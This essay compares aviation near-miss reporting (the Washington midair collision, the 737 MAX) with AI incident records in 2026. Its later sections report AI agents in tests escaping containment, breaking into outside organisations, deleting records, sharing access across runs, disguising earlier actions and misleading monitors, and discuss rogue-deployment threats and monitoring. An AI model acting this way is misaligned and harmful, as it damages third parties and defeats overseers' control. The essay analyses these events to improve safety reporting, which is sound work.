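- The Army should monitor flight data from the helicopters it flies in US civil airspace.

The public database departs from the confidentiality of ASIAS. Airlines can't withhold radar data, so publishing these encounters should do little harm to voluntary reporting. It would also let local officials and outside researchers compare airports for themselves.

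The NTSB also wants better warnings in the cockpit. Aircraft in busy airspace must already broadcast their position through ADS-B Out, although military aircraft have exemptions. ADS-B In lets a crew receive those broadcasts. In the NTSB's simulation, an alert based on ADS-B In would have reached the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision, instead of about 20. In another simulation, a newer collision-avoidance system, modified to allow resolution advisories down to 300 feet, reduced the risk of a near midair collision by more than 90%. The FAA would still have to check how many needless advisories the change would cause.

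The FAA restricted helicopters immediately after the crash and removed the relevant part of Route 4 from its charts in March 2025. Controllers may no longer rely solely on pilots to see and avoid other aircraft, according to NDTV's *US Congress Agrees On Civilian Plane Locator Mandate After 2025 Midair Collision*. The agency also cut the airport's arrival limit from 36 an hour to 26, then raised it to 30 in January 2026, according to UA.News' *US calls for stronger flight safety near Washington*.

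These changes remove the conflict that caused the crash, but the FAA has been slower to fix the way it finds hazards. In September 2026 the NTSB rated 11 of the agency's 33 responses unacceptable, including its position on ADS-B In (Ryan, *NTSB*, AVweb, 2026). A National Academies committee reported in November that the FAA had not consistently used its safety information to find emerging hazards or check whether its fixes worked (*National Academies Warns of Continued Safety Risks at DCA*, AVweb). The Army's investigation found "breakdowns across all layers of conflict management" (*Army findings inject urgency into air safety bill talks*, Roll Call, 2026).

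The new procedures have already failed once. The FAA now stops airport traffic when a helicopter is on a conflicting route, but on 4 August 2026 an airliner took off from Reagan National just as the president's helicopter left the White House. CBS News' *Marine One's warning calls before mishap went unheard* reports that controllers did not hear the helicopter's advance warning calls. The aircraft came within about 0.8 miles horizontally and 700 feet vertically of each other. The vertical distance was too large for the incident to have counted among the 15,214 earlier encounters, but the incident showed that the new rule depended on a radio link that both sides already knew was unreliable. The FAA then moved an antenna and reviewed the procedure.

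Congress has not yet passed a law requiring ADS-B In, though the NTSB has recommended such a requirement since 2008. In December 2025 the Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, which would have required it for commercial and military flights in busy airspace. The bill failed in the House by one vote after the Pentagon withdrew its support, according to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz*. The House passed its own ALERT Act in April 2026. On 17 November, negotiators announced an agreement in principle to require ADS-B In on civilian aircraft, but AviationPros' *Lawmakers Advance Aviation Safety Legislation, Amid FAA Funding Debacle* notes that they had no bill text and no deal on military aircraft.

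The military provisions were still unsettled in December, when the Army postponed the training flights it had planned to resume near the airport that month. An Army official said the Army hoped to resume them in January, according to AVweb's *Army Delays Resumption of Helicopter Flights Near DCA*.

### The 737 MAX: few flights and almost no near misses

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. In both cases a faulty sensor caused new software to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly.

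Boeing had added the software, called MCAS, because the MAX's larger engines changed how the plane handled when its nose was high. A sensor measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle was too steep, MCAS moved part of the tail to bring the nose down. The plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, so a single false reading could activate it. If the pilots corrected the movement, MCAS could activate again a few seconds later.

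Airlines had flown the MAX for only 17 months before the Lion Air crash. Suppose the fleet had made 250,000 flights by then without a fatal accident. By the rule of three, that record could rule out only fatal accident rates above 12 per million flights, more than 100 times Airbus's worldwide figure for 2025. An aircraft much more dangerous than the old 737 could easily have had the same record.

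Precursors did not help either, because there were almost none to count. Only three false activations of MCAS in airline service are publicly known, and two of them ended in crashes.

The third activation was on the same Lion Air aircraft, the evening before it crashed. The crew turned off the motor that was moving the tail, adjusted the tail by hand and continued to Jakarta. Indonesian investigators found that the captain reported faulty speed and altitude readings, but did not mention the continuous stall warning or the switches he had used. Maintenance staff therefore had an incomplete description of the problem, and another crew flew the aircraft the next morning.

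United's warning about Dulles came six weeks before the TWA crash, but this warning came only hours before the Lion Air crash. NASA needs longer than that to screen a report, so a national reporting system almost certainly would not have saved the aircraft, though a fuller entry in the maintenance log might have.

Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, with the FAA's agreement. A pilot who experienced a false activation wouldn't have known what to call it, and an airline analyst would have had no reason to write software to search for one.

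### What Boeing knew before the first crash

The useful warnings came from the design process. A House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. The committee found that Boeing did not give the FAA the test result. In 2015 a Boeing employee asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor.

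Boeing's simulator tests also reproduced the unwanted nose-down movement without the sensor failure that would cause it, the NTSB reported in 2019. In a real failure, the pilots would face a stall warning and alerts about their speed and altitude as well as the nose-down movement, so the problem was easier to identify in the tests than it would be for an airline crew.

The employee's question stands out in hindsight, but engineers on a new airliner raise many concerns, and most don't describe a future crash. The question alone would not have justified stopping the program. Together with the simulator result, though, it justified a test with a failed sensor and all the resulting alarms. Boeing could have run that test without waiting for flight data.

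Congress later required manufacturers to have safety management systems, which at least applies the requirement at the right stage. Such a system would have worked at Boeing only if managers had acted on a concern that could delay the aircraft and raise training costs.

### The FAA's estimate between the crashes

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to tell pilots how to respond if the nose moved down by itself. In December 2018, FAA engineers estimated that without a software change, the MAX would have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the change. The House committee made the estimate public a year later.

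The FAA's decision depended on how likely a crash was before the new software was ready, and it was not planning to accept 15 crashes. If the fleet eventually grew to 4,800 aircraft, each flying for 30 years, 15 crashes would mean one for every 9,600 aircraft-years (years of flying by a single aircraft). About 300 aircraft were in service during the 19 weeks between the two crashes, or roughly 109 aircraft-years. At that rate, the chance of a second crash in that time was only about 1%.

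But the committee's chairman said that the FAA's estimate assumed 99 out of 100 crews would handle the failure correctly. If the risk rises in proportion to the share of crews who fail, this assumption makes an enormous difference:

| Crews who handle the failure | Chance of another crash in 19 weeks |
|---|---|
| 99 in 100 | 1% |
| 90 in 100 | 11% |
| 50 in 100 | 43% |

The FAA had very little evidence for the 99%. One Lion Air crew had coped and one had not, though neither had received the new instructions. Boeing's test pilot had struggled in the simulator, but the FAA didn't know that. The agency's method for estimating the risk was reasonable, but the result depended almost entirely on a guess about how crews would behave in an emergency. The FAA should have calculated the risk for several guesses. An 11% chance of another crash would have been a strong argument for grounding the aircraft.

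Reports from pilots would not have settled the question. American pilots sent NASA several reports about the MAX between the crashes. Two described the nose dropping after the pilots engaged the autopilot, but MCAS works only when the autopilot is off, so the cause was probably something else. Another pilot justifiably complained that the manual didn't explain the aircraft's systems properly, but that didn't help estimate how many crews would cope.

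The Ethiopian crew knew about the new instructions and at first turned off the motor that moved the tail. They were flying too fast to adjust the tail by hand, and the aircraft crashed after they turned the motor back on. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after regulators in China, Europe and elsewhere had done so. It allowed flights to resume in November 2020, with software that compares both sensors and doesn't keep pushing the nose down.

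## What records of AI near misses exist

The most useful warnings about the 737 MAX came from tests Boeing ran before the aircraft carried passengers, and few people outside the company saw the results. Several of the most serious AI near misses of 2026 also happened during testing, and the companies involved hold nearly all the evidence.

These cases involve AI agents, which are AI systems that work through a task in many steps and can use tools such as a web browser. A developer can log every step, so an agent can leave a fuller record than a pilot does. But records of AI failures come from several kinds of source, and most of them can't be turned into a rate:

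| Source | Who makes the record | What leads to a record | Can anyone compute a rate? | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public incident collections | Editors or software, from published reports | Coverage, usually of harm | No | Everyone |
| System cards and incident reports | The developer | The developer decides to publish | Sometimes | Everyone |
| Internal logs | The developer's software | An agent runs, whatever happens | The developer can | The developer and outsiders it invites |
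| Controlled tests | An evaluator, such as a government institute | An agent runs in the test | Yes, for the test conditions | The evaluator, and others through its reports |

### Public collections

Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database in 2018, modelling it on aviation's practice of archiving its failures. Its editors draw largely on published reports, so they usually learn of an event after a journalist or a company has written about it. For example, the database's page on agents, *AI agent systems*, includes a 2025 cyber-espionage campaign that the developer Anthropic had itself identified. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that the database then held more than 2,000 reports of harm but did not track near misses. If an agent breaks into the wrong computer and then stops, journalists can't report it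 unless somebody discloses it.

McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would build and share their own collections, but in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) he writes that this has mostly not happened, and he blames liability. A company that writes a frank account of how its product hurt someone may have to give that account to the victim's lawyers. Airlines have the same problem with their own safety reports. Many companies collect complaints, bug reports and descriptions of flaws, which serve some of the same purposes without using the word "harm". McGregor notes that the laws in the European Union and California require reports only of the most serious or safety-critical cases.

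The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that gathers news coverage and labels events as incidents or hazards, so it can include events that hurt nobody. However, the same event can appear in more than one entry. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) covers a set of break-ins by Anthropic's agents. OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026) covers break-ins by both Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents, so adding up entries would count some break-ins twice.

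The second entry's AI-generated summary also says that both companies' agents escaped from controlled environments. OpenAI's agents did break out, but Anthropic's went through an internet connection that should have been closed. A safety team that relied on the summary could choose the wrong fix, because OpenAI needed a stronger barrier, while Anthropic needed to check that its barrier was in place.

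### What developers choose to publish

When developers release a new AI model, they usually publish a system card describing how they tested it and any worrying behaviour they saw. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, searched these cards and other public documents for cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 such cases. Of these, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, three from an OpenAI blog post, 18 from METR's own tests and two from companies that shared them anonymously.

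METR could include only incidents that a company had described in enough detail, so a company that publishes more looks worse. The counts therefore don't show that Anthropic's models misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's. METR was also selective with its own results. Its staff found more than 100 solutions that they judged to be cheating, and after a quick review kept the ones they found most interesting.

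As with NASA's database, the descriptions of incidents are more useful than the number of them. In 25 of the 44 cases the agent went beyond its task and was deceptive in some way, and in five it took steps that might have fooled a user who looked closely. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased its logs, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught every case. But METR says it can't rule out much worse incidents that companies failed to notice or did not report.

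Developers also publish cases of deliberate misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes people who tried to use its Claude models for fraud, hacking and other harm between December 2025 and August 2026. These cases are closer to aviation security than to aviation safety because they involve people who intend harm. Anthropic chose which cases to include and gives no rate of misuse.

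In September 2026, OpenAI said that neither it nor the wider field had a clear standard for reporting misalignment, or model behaviour that departs from what the developer intended, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The Decoder reports that METR has asked companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate, or at least review, the worst. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* describes an industry proposal called SAFE, whose members would report certain near misses.

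### Transcripts as flight recordings

A transcript is a log of an agent's actions and written reasoning. Transcripts are the closest thing AI has to flight recordings, because they exist whether or not anyone noticed a problem, and the developer can count them.

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two days later Anthropic began searching its own transcripts. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of them, Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations:

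6 ÷ 141,006 = about 1 in 23,500 runs

This is a real rate, which the public collections can't provide, but it is hard to interpret. Anthropic didn't say how many of the runs had a working internet connection. If only 1,000 did, the rate among those runs would be 1 in 167. Four of the six runs attacked the same organisation in the same exercise, so those four are hardly independent.

The search had also missed some transcripts. In August, while preparing material for METR to review, Anthropic found a seventh run, from January, that it counts as a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, many of which had nothing to do with hacking. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar severity. Seven runs in 481 million is about one in 69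 million, nearly 3,000 times lower than the first rate. The rate fell because the wider search covered far more transcripts, not because the agents had become safer.

An automated search can also miss an incident if it relies on a model's own account of what happened. When Anthropic tested new monitors on the incidents, those that read an agent's reasoning after the fact missed the case involving the model Claude Mythos 5, because they treated its written claim that its surroundings were simulated as true. Airlines have to deal with faulty sensors, but sensor readings don't include written reasoning that could lead a monitor to dismiss a problem.

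Flight recordings are poor at showing why a crew did something, and a transcript may not reliably show why an AI agent acted, even when it includes the agent's reasoning. In July Anthropic relied on Claude's stated reasoning to conclude that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise, and that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. In September it said it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. It withdrew much of its explanation, so any record that had listed the cause in July as "misconfigured test" would have needed revising.

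Anthropic revised its view partly because it could rerun the events. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through the transcript and edited what the model saw. Making it clearer that the systems were real did not change the model's behaviour much, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. They also reran an internal research model that had stopped its attack after identifying its target as real. It continued the attack in most of the reruns, so its decision to stop the first time may have been luck. Airlines cannot return a crew to 1,000 feet on a real approach to see what they would have done if the runway had been drier.

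Few people outside the developers can do any of this work. Anthropic has given METR access to its transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. METR and Redwood Research examined how OpenAI's agents behaved, but Fortune (2026) criticised OpenAI for limiting the scope of the outside investigation. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer did the same after a crash.

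In September a US senator asked OpenAI for a list of every incident in which its agents had escaped containment and done something unauthorised. The letter, published by Capitol Releases, cites a report in *Time* that an anonymous OpenAI employee said related incidents had "been happening for a while" inside the company. A single remark is weak evidence, and outsiders cannot check it.

### How long it took to find the 2026 cases

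The table below covers cases that came to light between July and September 2026 in which agents under test or training used or attacked outside systems without permission. It is not a complete list of the year's cases. One case in the table comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Delays run from the first day of the event and are given as a range where only the month is public.

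| Case | Happened | Found | Made public | Days to find | Days from finding to publication | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By 16 July; traced to OpenAI on 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI | At most 5; 9 to trace | 1 for OpenAI | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | Earliest in April | 24 July | 30 July | 85–114 for the earliest | 6 | Anthropic |
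| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August | 9 September | 182–242 | 9–39 | Anthropic |
| AISI's test | 25–28 July | 28 July | 4 August | 3 | 7 | AISI's security team |
| OpenAI agents on a German wiki | No dates given | By 4 September | 4 September | Unknown | Unknown | Independent researchers |

OpenAI's technical report describes how agents taking a hacking test got onto the internet on 8 July and then broke into Hugging Face to look for answers. They ran code on 41 of its production machines and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether its own data had been affected. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in only on 20 July,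 after an alert about its internal systems led staff to Hugging Face credentials the agents had collected. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them.

OpenAI had earlier chances to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board that agents had improvised, and saw agents getting internet access they weren't supposed to have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to the hacking test, but they decided they didn't need to stop the test. On 5 July, staff discovered that agents had taken control of an internal software server. OpenAI took the server offline, blocked the routes it knew about and resumed hacking tests on 7 July, four days before the break-in began.

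Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed and failed to act on. That is a bit harsh on the July response, which was quick. But OpenAI fixed the particular flaws that the agents had used, and the agents found another. The leaders responsible for incident response did not realise at the time how significant it was that agents were communicating with each other. OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

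In May, during unrelated work, OpenAI's agents had also used other people's Hugging Face credentials that they found online. The public learned of this only from the technical report of 26 August.

Anthropic took much longer to find its cases because nobody was looking for them. In the most serious one, Claude got into a company's database and deleted records. In another, 15 outside systems ran harmful software that Claude had published. Of the three organisations in the July disclosure, Anthropic had reached two, and neither had noticed anything. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the agent in the January case had tried to give up eight times, but a fault in the test setup kept it running. It eventually broke into an outsider's machine and read one person's private information.

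Anthropic needed an outside prompt each time. OpenAI's disclosure led to its first search, and its work with METR led to the discovery of the fourth incident. This is encouraging in one way, since Anthropic checked its records within two days of a competitor's public warning, while United's warning had not reached TWA after six weeks. But the number of known cases depends heavily on who has searched. Without Anthropic's two searches, the table would have two fewer rows. METR has made an initial scan of its own tests and reported that it had no evidence of agents hacking outsiders (METR, 2026).

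The wiki case came to light only because an outside group, Nightingale Collective, found about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and were sharing answers during a research task. OpenAI confirmed the incident, but its monitoring had a gap, since it learned about its agents' messages from the website's readers.

### One test with a known number of runs

AISI's case is unusual because it includes a clear denominator. The institute ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, to compare an existing simulated network with a new one. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions, aimed at real people and organisations, in 10 of those runs. Two of the actions came from one run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest from Mythos 5, which gives these rates:

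| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11–35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 1–15% |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 5–14% |

The intervals are probably too narrow because they were calculated as if the runs were independent, but one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions were also part of a single sustained effort by one agent, so counting actions would overstate the number of separate problems.

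The rates apply only to AISI's test conditions. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters against hacking. It had not told them to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the exercise by permitted means. An ordinary customer's agent works under very different conditions, and AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

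The 8% can't be compared with Anthropic's 1 in 23,500 either, though it is about 1,900 times as high. AISI counted failed attempts as well as successful ones, while Anthropic counted only successful break-ins. All of AISI's agents were online, but Anthropic's denominator may include many runs in which the agent couldn't reach anyone.

A rate like this is useful for comparing models or safeguards under the same conditions. Suppose a developer retrains Mythos 5 and wants to know whether the share of runs with unsanctioned actions has halved from 21%. By the standards used earlier for accident rates, the developer would need about 150 independent runs before the change and 150 after. The comparable figure for airline accidents was about 360 million flights in each period.

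Anthropic has made a comparison of this kind by recreating parts of its incidents in a simulation. Mythos 5 committed a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. The drop is hard to interpret because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. A more realistic test might resolve this, but realism can require a connection to the outside world, and such a connection allowed AISI's agents to bother real software maintainers.

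Tests, like the software that checks flight recordings, can miss hazards that no one thought to include. Anthropic's pre-release audits of its models did not detect misalignment this severe. Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

### Precursors of which accident?

Several of these events were near misses only in the sense that they could have been worse. The company whose records Claude deleted had already been harmed. AISI's most serious case is a clearer near miss, because the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press for its approval, but a human maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

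The best-supported precursor is an agent getting internet access that its developer meant to block. This comes before a break-in at an outside organisation, because an agent can't attack anyone on the internet without reaching it. OpenAI staff had seen disallowed access more than six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. To judge how strong a warning such access is, an analyst would also need to know how often agents got online and did nothing harmful. The developers could work this out from their logs, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gave the figure in its incident reports.

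The step from these break-ins to a severe loss, such as an agent disabling a hospital or a power grid, is much bigger. None of the cases in the table led to such a loss, but there are too few of them to show that the risk is low. If each of the seven Anthropic runs had the same independent chance of causing a severe loss, seven runs without one would rule out, with 95% confidence, only chances above 35%. The true chance could be tiny. The agents mostly got in through basic weaknesses such as poor passwords, and a hospital may or may not be better protected than the companies they reached.

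The link is weakest for the accident that worries many AI researchers most, in which agents keep operating after their developer has tried to stop them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed an early stage of this, which it calls a rogue deployment, at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR thinks some of its 44 incidents were nearly as severe as what setting up a minimal rogue deployment would require, but that agents are far from being able to sustain one against a determined effort to shut it down.

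Some details of the summer's cases support the worrying interpretation. OpenAI's agents passed information between separate test runs, and agents in a later run used material left by earlier ones to regain administrator access. One of AISI's agents edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone challenged it. Other details count against that interpretation. Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no concealment and no goals beyond the assigned task in its four incidents. Once OpenAI's staff understood what was happening, they removed within hours 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and shut down the models involved over the following days.

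Aviation analysts can check fast arrivals against past runway overruns, but there is no known accident in which an AI agent resisted shutdown, so analysts have nothing to check that behaviour against. Researchers can argue that agents that share access and hide what they did are a step towards such an accident. I see no flaw in the logic of recording this behaviour, but how often it would lead to a loss of control is still conjecture.

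## Whether AI could have an aviation-style safety data system

Several groups proposed or built reporting systems for AI in 2026, and some of them cite NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) as a model. They can copy its confidentiality rules fairly easily. Aviation also has a count of flights, recordings that can be compared with one another, and a regulator that can order changes, all of which are harder to copy.

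### SAFE, the industry's draft

The most detailed industry proposal is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) opened the draft for comment on 4 August on behalf of a coalition called the Open Secure AI Alliance. The drafters included staff from Nvidia, Cisco and Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face three weeks earlier.

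Members would report cases in which an AI system gets into an outside system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it shouldn't. They would also report certain near misses. Axios and Cybersecurity Dive describe these deadlines:

- Members notify affected organisations as soon as possible, and customers within 72 hours of a credible data exposure.
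- They send SAFE a confidential first report within four business days.
- They publish a preliminary factual report within 30 days, when appropriate.
- They provide an update on the fix within 90 days.

The draft's rule that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable" is sensible. Anthropic withdrew much of its explanation of its agents' break-ins within two months, but nobody disputed that the break-ins had happened. If the duty to report had depended on the cause, the company would have been left arguing about whether it had to report.

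SAFE's deadlines would probably not have made the known cases public much sooner. Anthropic published its first three incidents on the fourth business day after finding them, but the earliest had happened in April. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga cites other delays, including the 72 days Anthropic took to detect a false tip to Philadelphia police. If SAFE's deadlines start when a company discovers an event, they don't help when the company isn't looking. Requiring companies to search transcripts every month, as airlines routinely search flight recordings, would do more to bring incidents to light sooner.

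SAFE has no legal safe harbour, which would protect companies from penalties or lawsuits if they reported under set conditions. Axios reports that the Open Secure AI Alliance is relying on the cybersecurity industry's habit of sharing information about threats. OpenAI and Anthropic were not members of the alliance in August, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In early September the alliance's home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still listed SAFE as a request for comments.

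SAFE's supporters also misdescribe ASRS, the system they take as their model. The Linux Foundation writes that ASRS analyses flight accidents, but NASA passes accident reports to the authorities. An Nvidia vice president told Axios that the software around an AI agent could act as its flight recorder, but ASRS works mainly from what people write. SAFE would collect technical evidence from companies, which makes it closer to ASIAS, the pooled airline database. Instead of individual pilots, who can decide to write to NASA in an evening, SAFE would have to persuade companies, which will consult their lawyers before sharing data.

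### FLARE-AI, for people outside the developers

FLARE-AI lets anyone report a flaw in a general-purpose AI system. A researcher who finds a prompt that defeats one chatbot's safeguards may want to warn a dozen organisations, because the same prompt will often work on other companies' models. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that filling in the forms could take a day or more. The 12 existing reporting systems they compared asked for different information and sorted harms into incompatible categories.

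FLARE-AI's reporting form has six required questions and up to 30 in all. It turns the answers into a single machine-readable report for developers, security bodies and incident databases. It accepts reports of flaws that have not hurt anyone, so it covers near misses. Sending one report to many recipients directly addresses the failure that kept United's warning about Dulles from reaching TWA.

When the tool launched in July 2026, it was a demonstration, and only a few organisations had agreed to receive its reports. It can't grant legal immunity, although its creators have argued that good-faith researchers deserve legal protection. Outsiders mostly see released products, while many of the worst events of 2026 happened in developers' internal tests.

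### What governments ask for

No American federal law requires AI developers to report safety incidents, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper *Delo*. Bills that would have required such reports stalled in Congress. The government has instead published voluntary guidance in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the federal standards institute NIST and two security agencies, NSA and CISA. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.

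The guidance defines a control incident as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise limits set by its operator. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. Under these definitions, an agent that gets onto the internet against its developer's wishes has probably had an incident, even if it harms nobody. An airline analyst would be more likely to call it a near miss, or a precursor of a break-in. Anyone adding up reports from different systems will have to check how each system defines these terms.

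The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that, in the guidance, the agencies ask developers to share both kinds of event with centres at NIST and the NSA. In October, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force went further and said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, according to Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, and it began designing a process for them to do so. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* reports that the task force is considering compulsory reporting. Its recommendations are due in early February 2027, 120 days after its creation on 4 October.

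In November the task force's officials urged federal agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, to encourage reporting. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني* relays this from a Bloomberg story that quoted an unnamed official. Such a limit would be a step towards a safe harbour, but a company's lawyers would want it in a binding rule.

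The European Union and some American states already have compulsory incident reporting systems. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, uses the Hugging Face break-in to test them. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation or make developers share what they learn with the rest of the industry. California officials said the break-in fell below the state's reporting threshold. If a break-in that serious doesn't have to be reported, California is unlikely to hear about many near misses.

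| System | Covers near misses? | Who receives reports | Protection for reporters | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | Some | SAFE and affected organisations | Confidentiality, but no safe harbour | Draft |
| FLARE-AI | Yes | Developers, security bodies and databases that the reporter selects | No legal immunity | Demonstration with few recipients |
| US federal guidance | Yes | Centres at NIST and the NSA | Officials have urged agencies to limit liability | Published, voluntary |
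| EU and California rules | GovAI wants them added | EU or state authorities | GovAI wants to pilot a safe harbour | In force |

### Six conditions that aviation meets

Aviation's programs rely on conditions that people in the industry rarely need to mention. AI meets some of them already and could meet others if developers and governments chose to:

| Condition | In aviation | In AI |
|---|---|---|
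| Known accident types | Decades of investigated crashes | Met for break-ins, not for loss of control over an agent |
| Measurable exposure | Flights | Could be met by design |
| Comparable recordings | Flight recorders | Could be met by design |
| A stable system | Aircraft types that fly for decades | May not be met for models, but could be for the controls around them |
| A trusted recipient | NASA | Could be met by design |
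| Someone with power to act | Airlines and the FAA | Partly met, because developers can fix their own systems |

### Types of accident

CAST could start with a few common types of crash that investigators had already studied in detail, so analysts knew which precursors to look for. AI now has one comparable type of event, in which an agent breaks into an outside organisation. This has happened several times, and investigators have traced the steps from blocked internet access to stolen credentials to the break-in.

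The federal definition of a control incident is much broader, covering unauthorised payments, messages to strangers and misuse of physical machinery as well as hacking. These have different precursors and need different fixes, so a single total would be of little use to an analyst, as would an aviation total that combined runway overruns with scalds in the cabin. NIST, NSA and CISA list severity scores for incidents as future work.

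The definition also leaves out actions that an attacker causes, for example by hiding instructions in a web page that an agent reads. The agencies have a good reason for this, since a tricked agent needs a different remedy from one that exceeds its limits unprompted. But if an agent deletes a hospital's records, the hospital needs to know in either case. To apply the definition, someone also has to establish why the agent acted, and Anthropic's experience suggests that this can take months. It would be more practical to record what happened first and assign the cause later.

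### What to divide by

A flight is a natural unit of exposure because every flight has one takeoff and one landing, the phases where much of the risk is concentrated. AI agents have no obvious equivalent. Suppose two agents each try to get around a network barrier ten times in a month:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Average length of a run | 10 minutes | 10 hours |
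| Attempts per 1,000 runs | 1 | 10 |
| Attempts per 1,000 hours | 6 | 1 |

Agent B looks ten times worse per run and six times better per hour. Both rates are correct, so a company could publish whichever made its agent look safer.

A better denominator would be the number of runs in which the agent had the opportunity to cause an incident. For break-ins, that might mean runs with hacking tools and a live internet connection. Anthropic's published rate lacks this figure. Developers could log these runs automatically, and SAFE could ask members for monthly totals along with their incident reports. Incident counts are hard to interpret without such totals. The Mitiga executive counts about 30 cases that four developers disclosed between July and October 2026, and thinks more than 80 cases have been documented, but neither figure can be converted into a rate.

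The federal guidance also suggests a way to produce a useful precursor. Developers can plant canaries, decoys that reveal when an agent has reached somewhere it shouldn't be. A canary works like a limit in flight data monitoring. If an agent sets off canaries in 20 of 10,000 runs one month and 10 of 10,000 the next, the developer can track the rate without waiting for an outsider to be harmed.

### Recordings that others can read

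Developers already have detailed transcripts, so this is the condition where AI comes closest to aviation. In its draft, SAFE asks members to preserve prompts, records of every tool an agent used, and the permissions and credentials it held. If they all kept these in the same format, one company could search its own records for a pattern that another had found. Airlines also lacked a common format when they began pooling their data.

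Some problems are specific to AI. An agent may be able to change its own logs, so the developer has to store them where the agent can't reach them. The Mitiga executive recommends relying instead on logs from the system that the agent acted on, because the agent doesn't write them. Transcripts are also much harder to de-identify than flight recordings. An airline can delete a pilot's name and keep the descent rate, but a transcript may contain a customer's source code or medical history, and removing these details may also remove the explanation for what the agent did. The National Academies suggested that each airline run the same analysis on its own data and share only the result, and the difficulty of de-identifying transcripts is a reason for AI companies to do the same.

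Finally, an agent's written reasoning can be wrong about why it acted. Common formats won't fix that, so a shared database should keep what an agent did separate from the reasons it gave.

### A system that changes every few months

The arithmetic for detecting that a precursor has halved is the same for independent runs of an AI agent as for flights:

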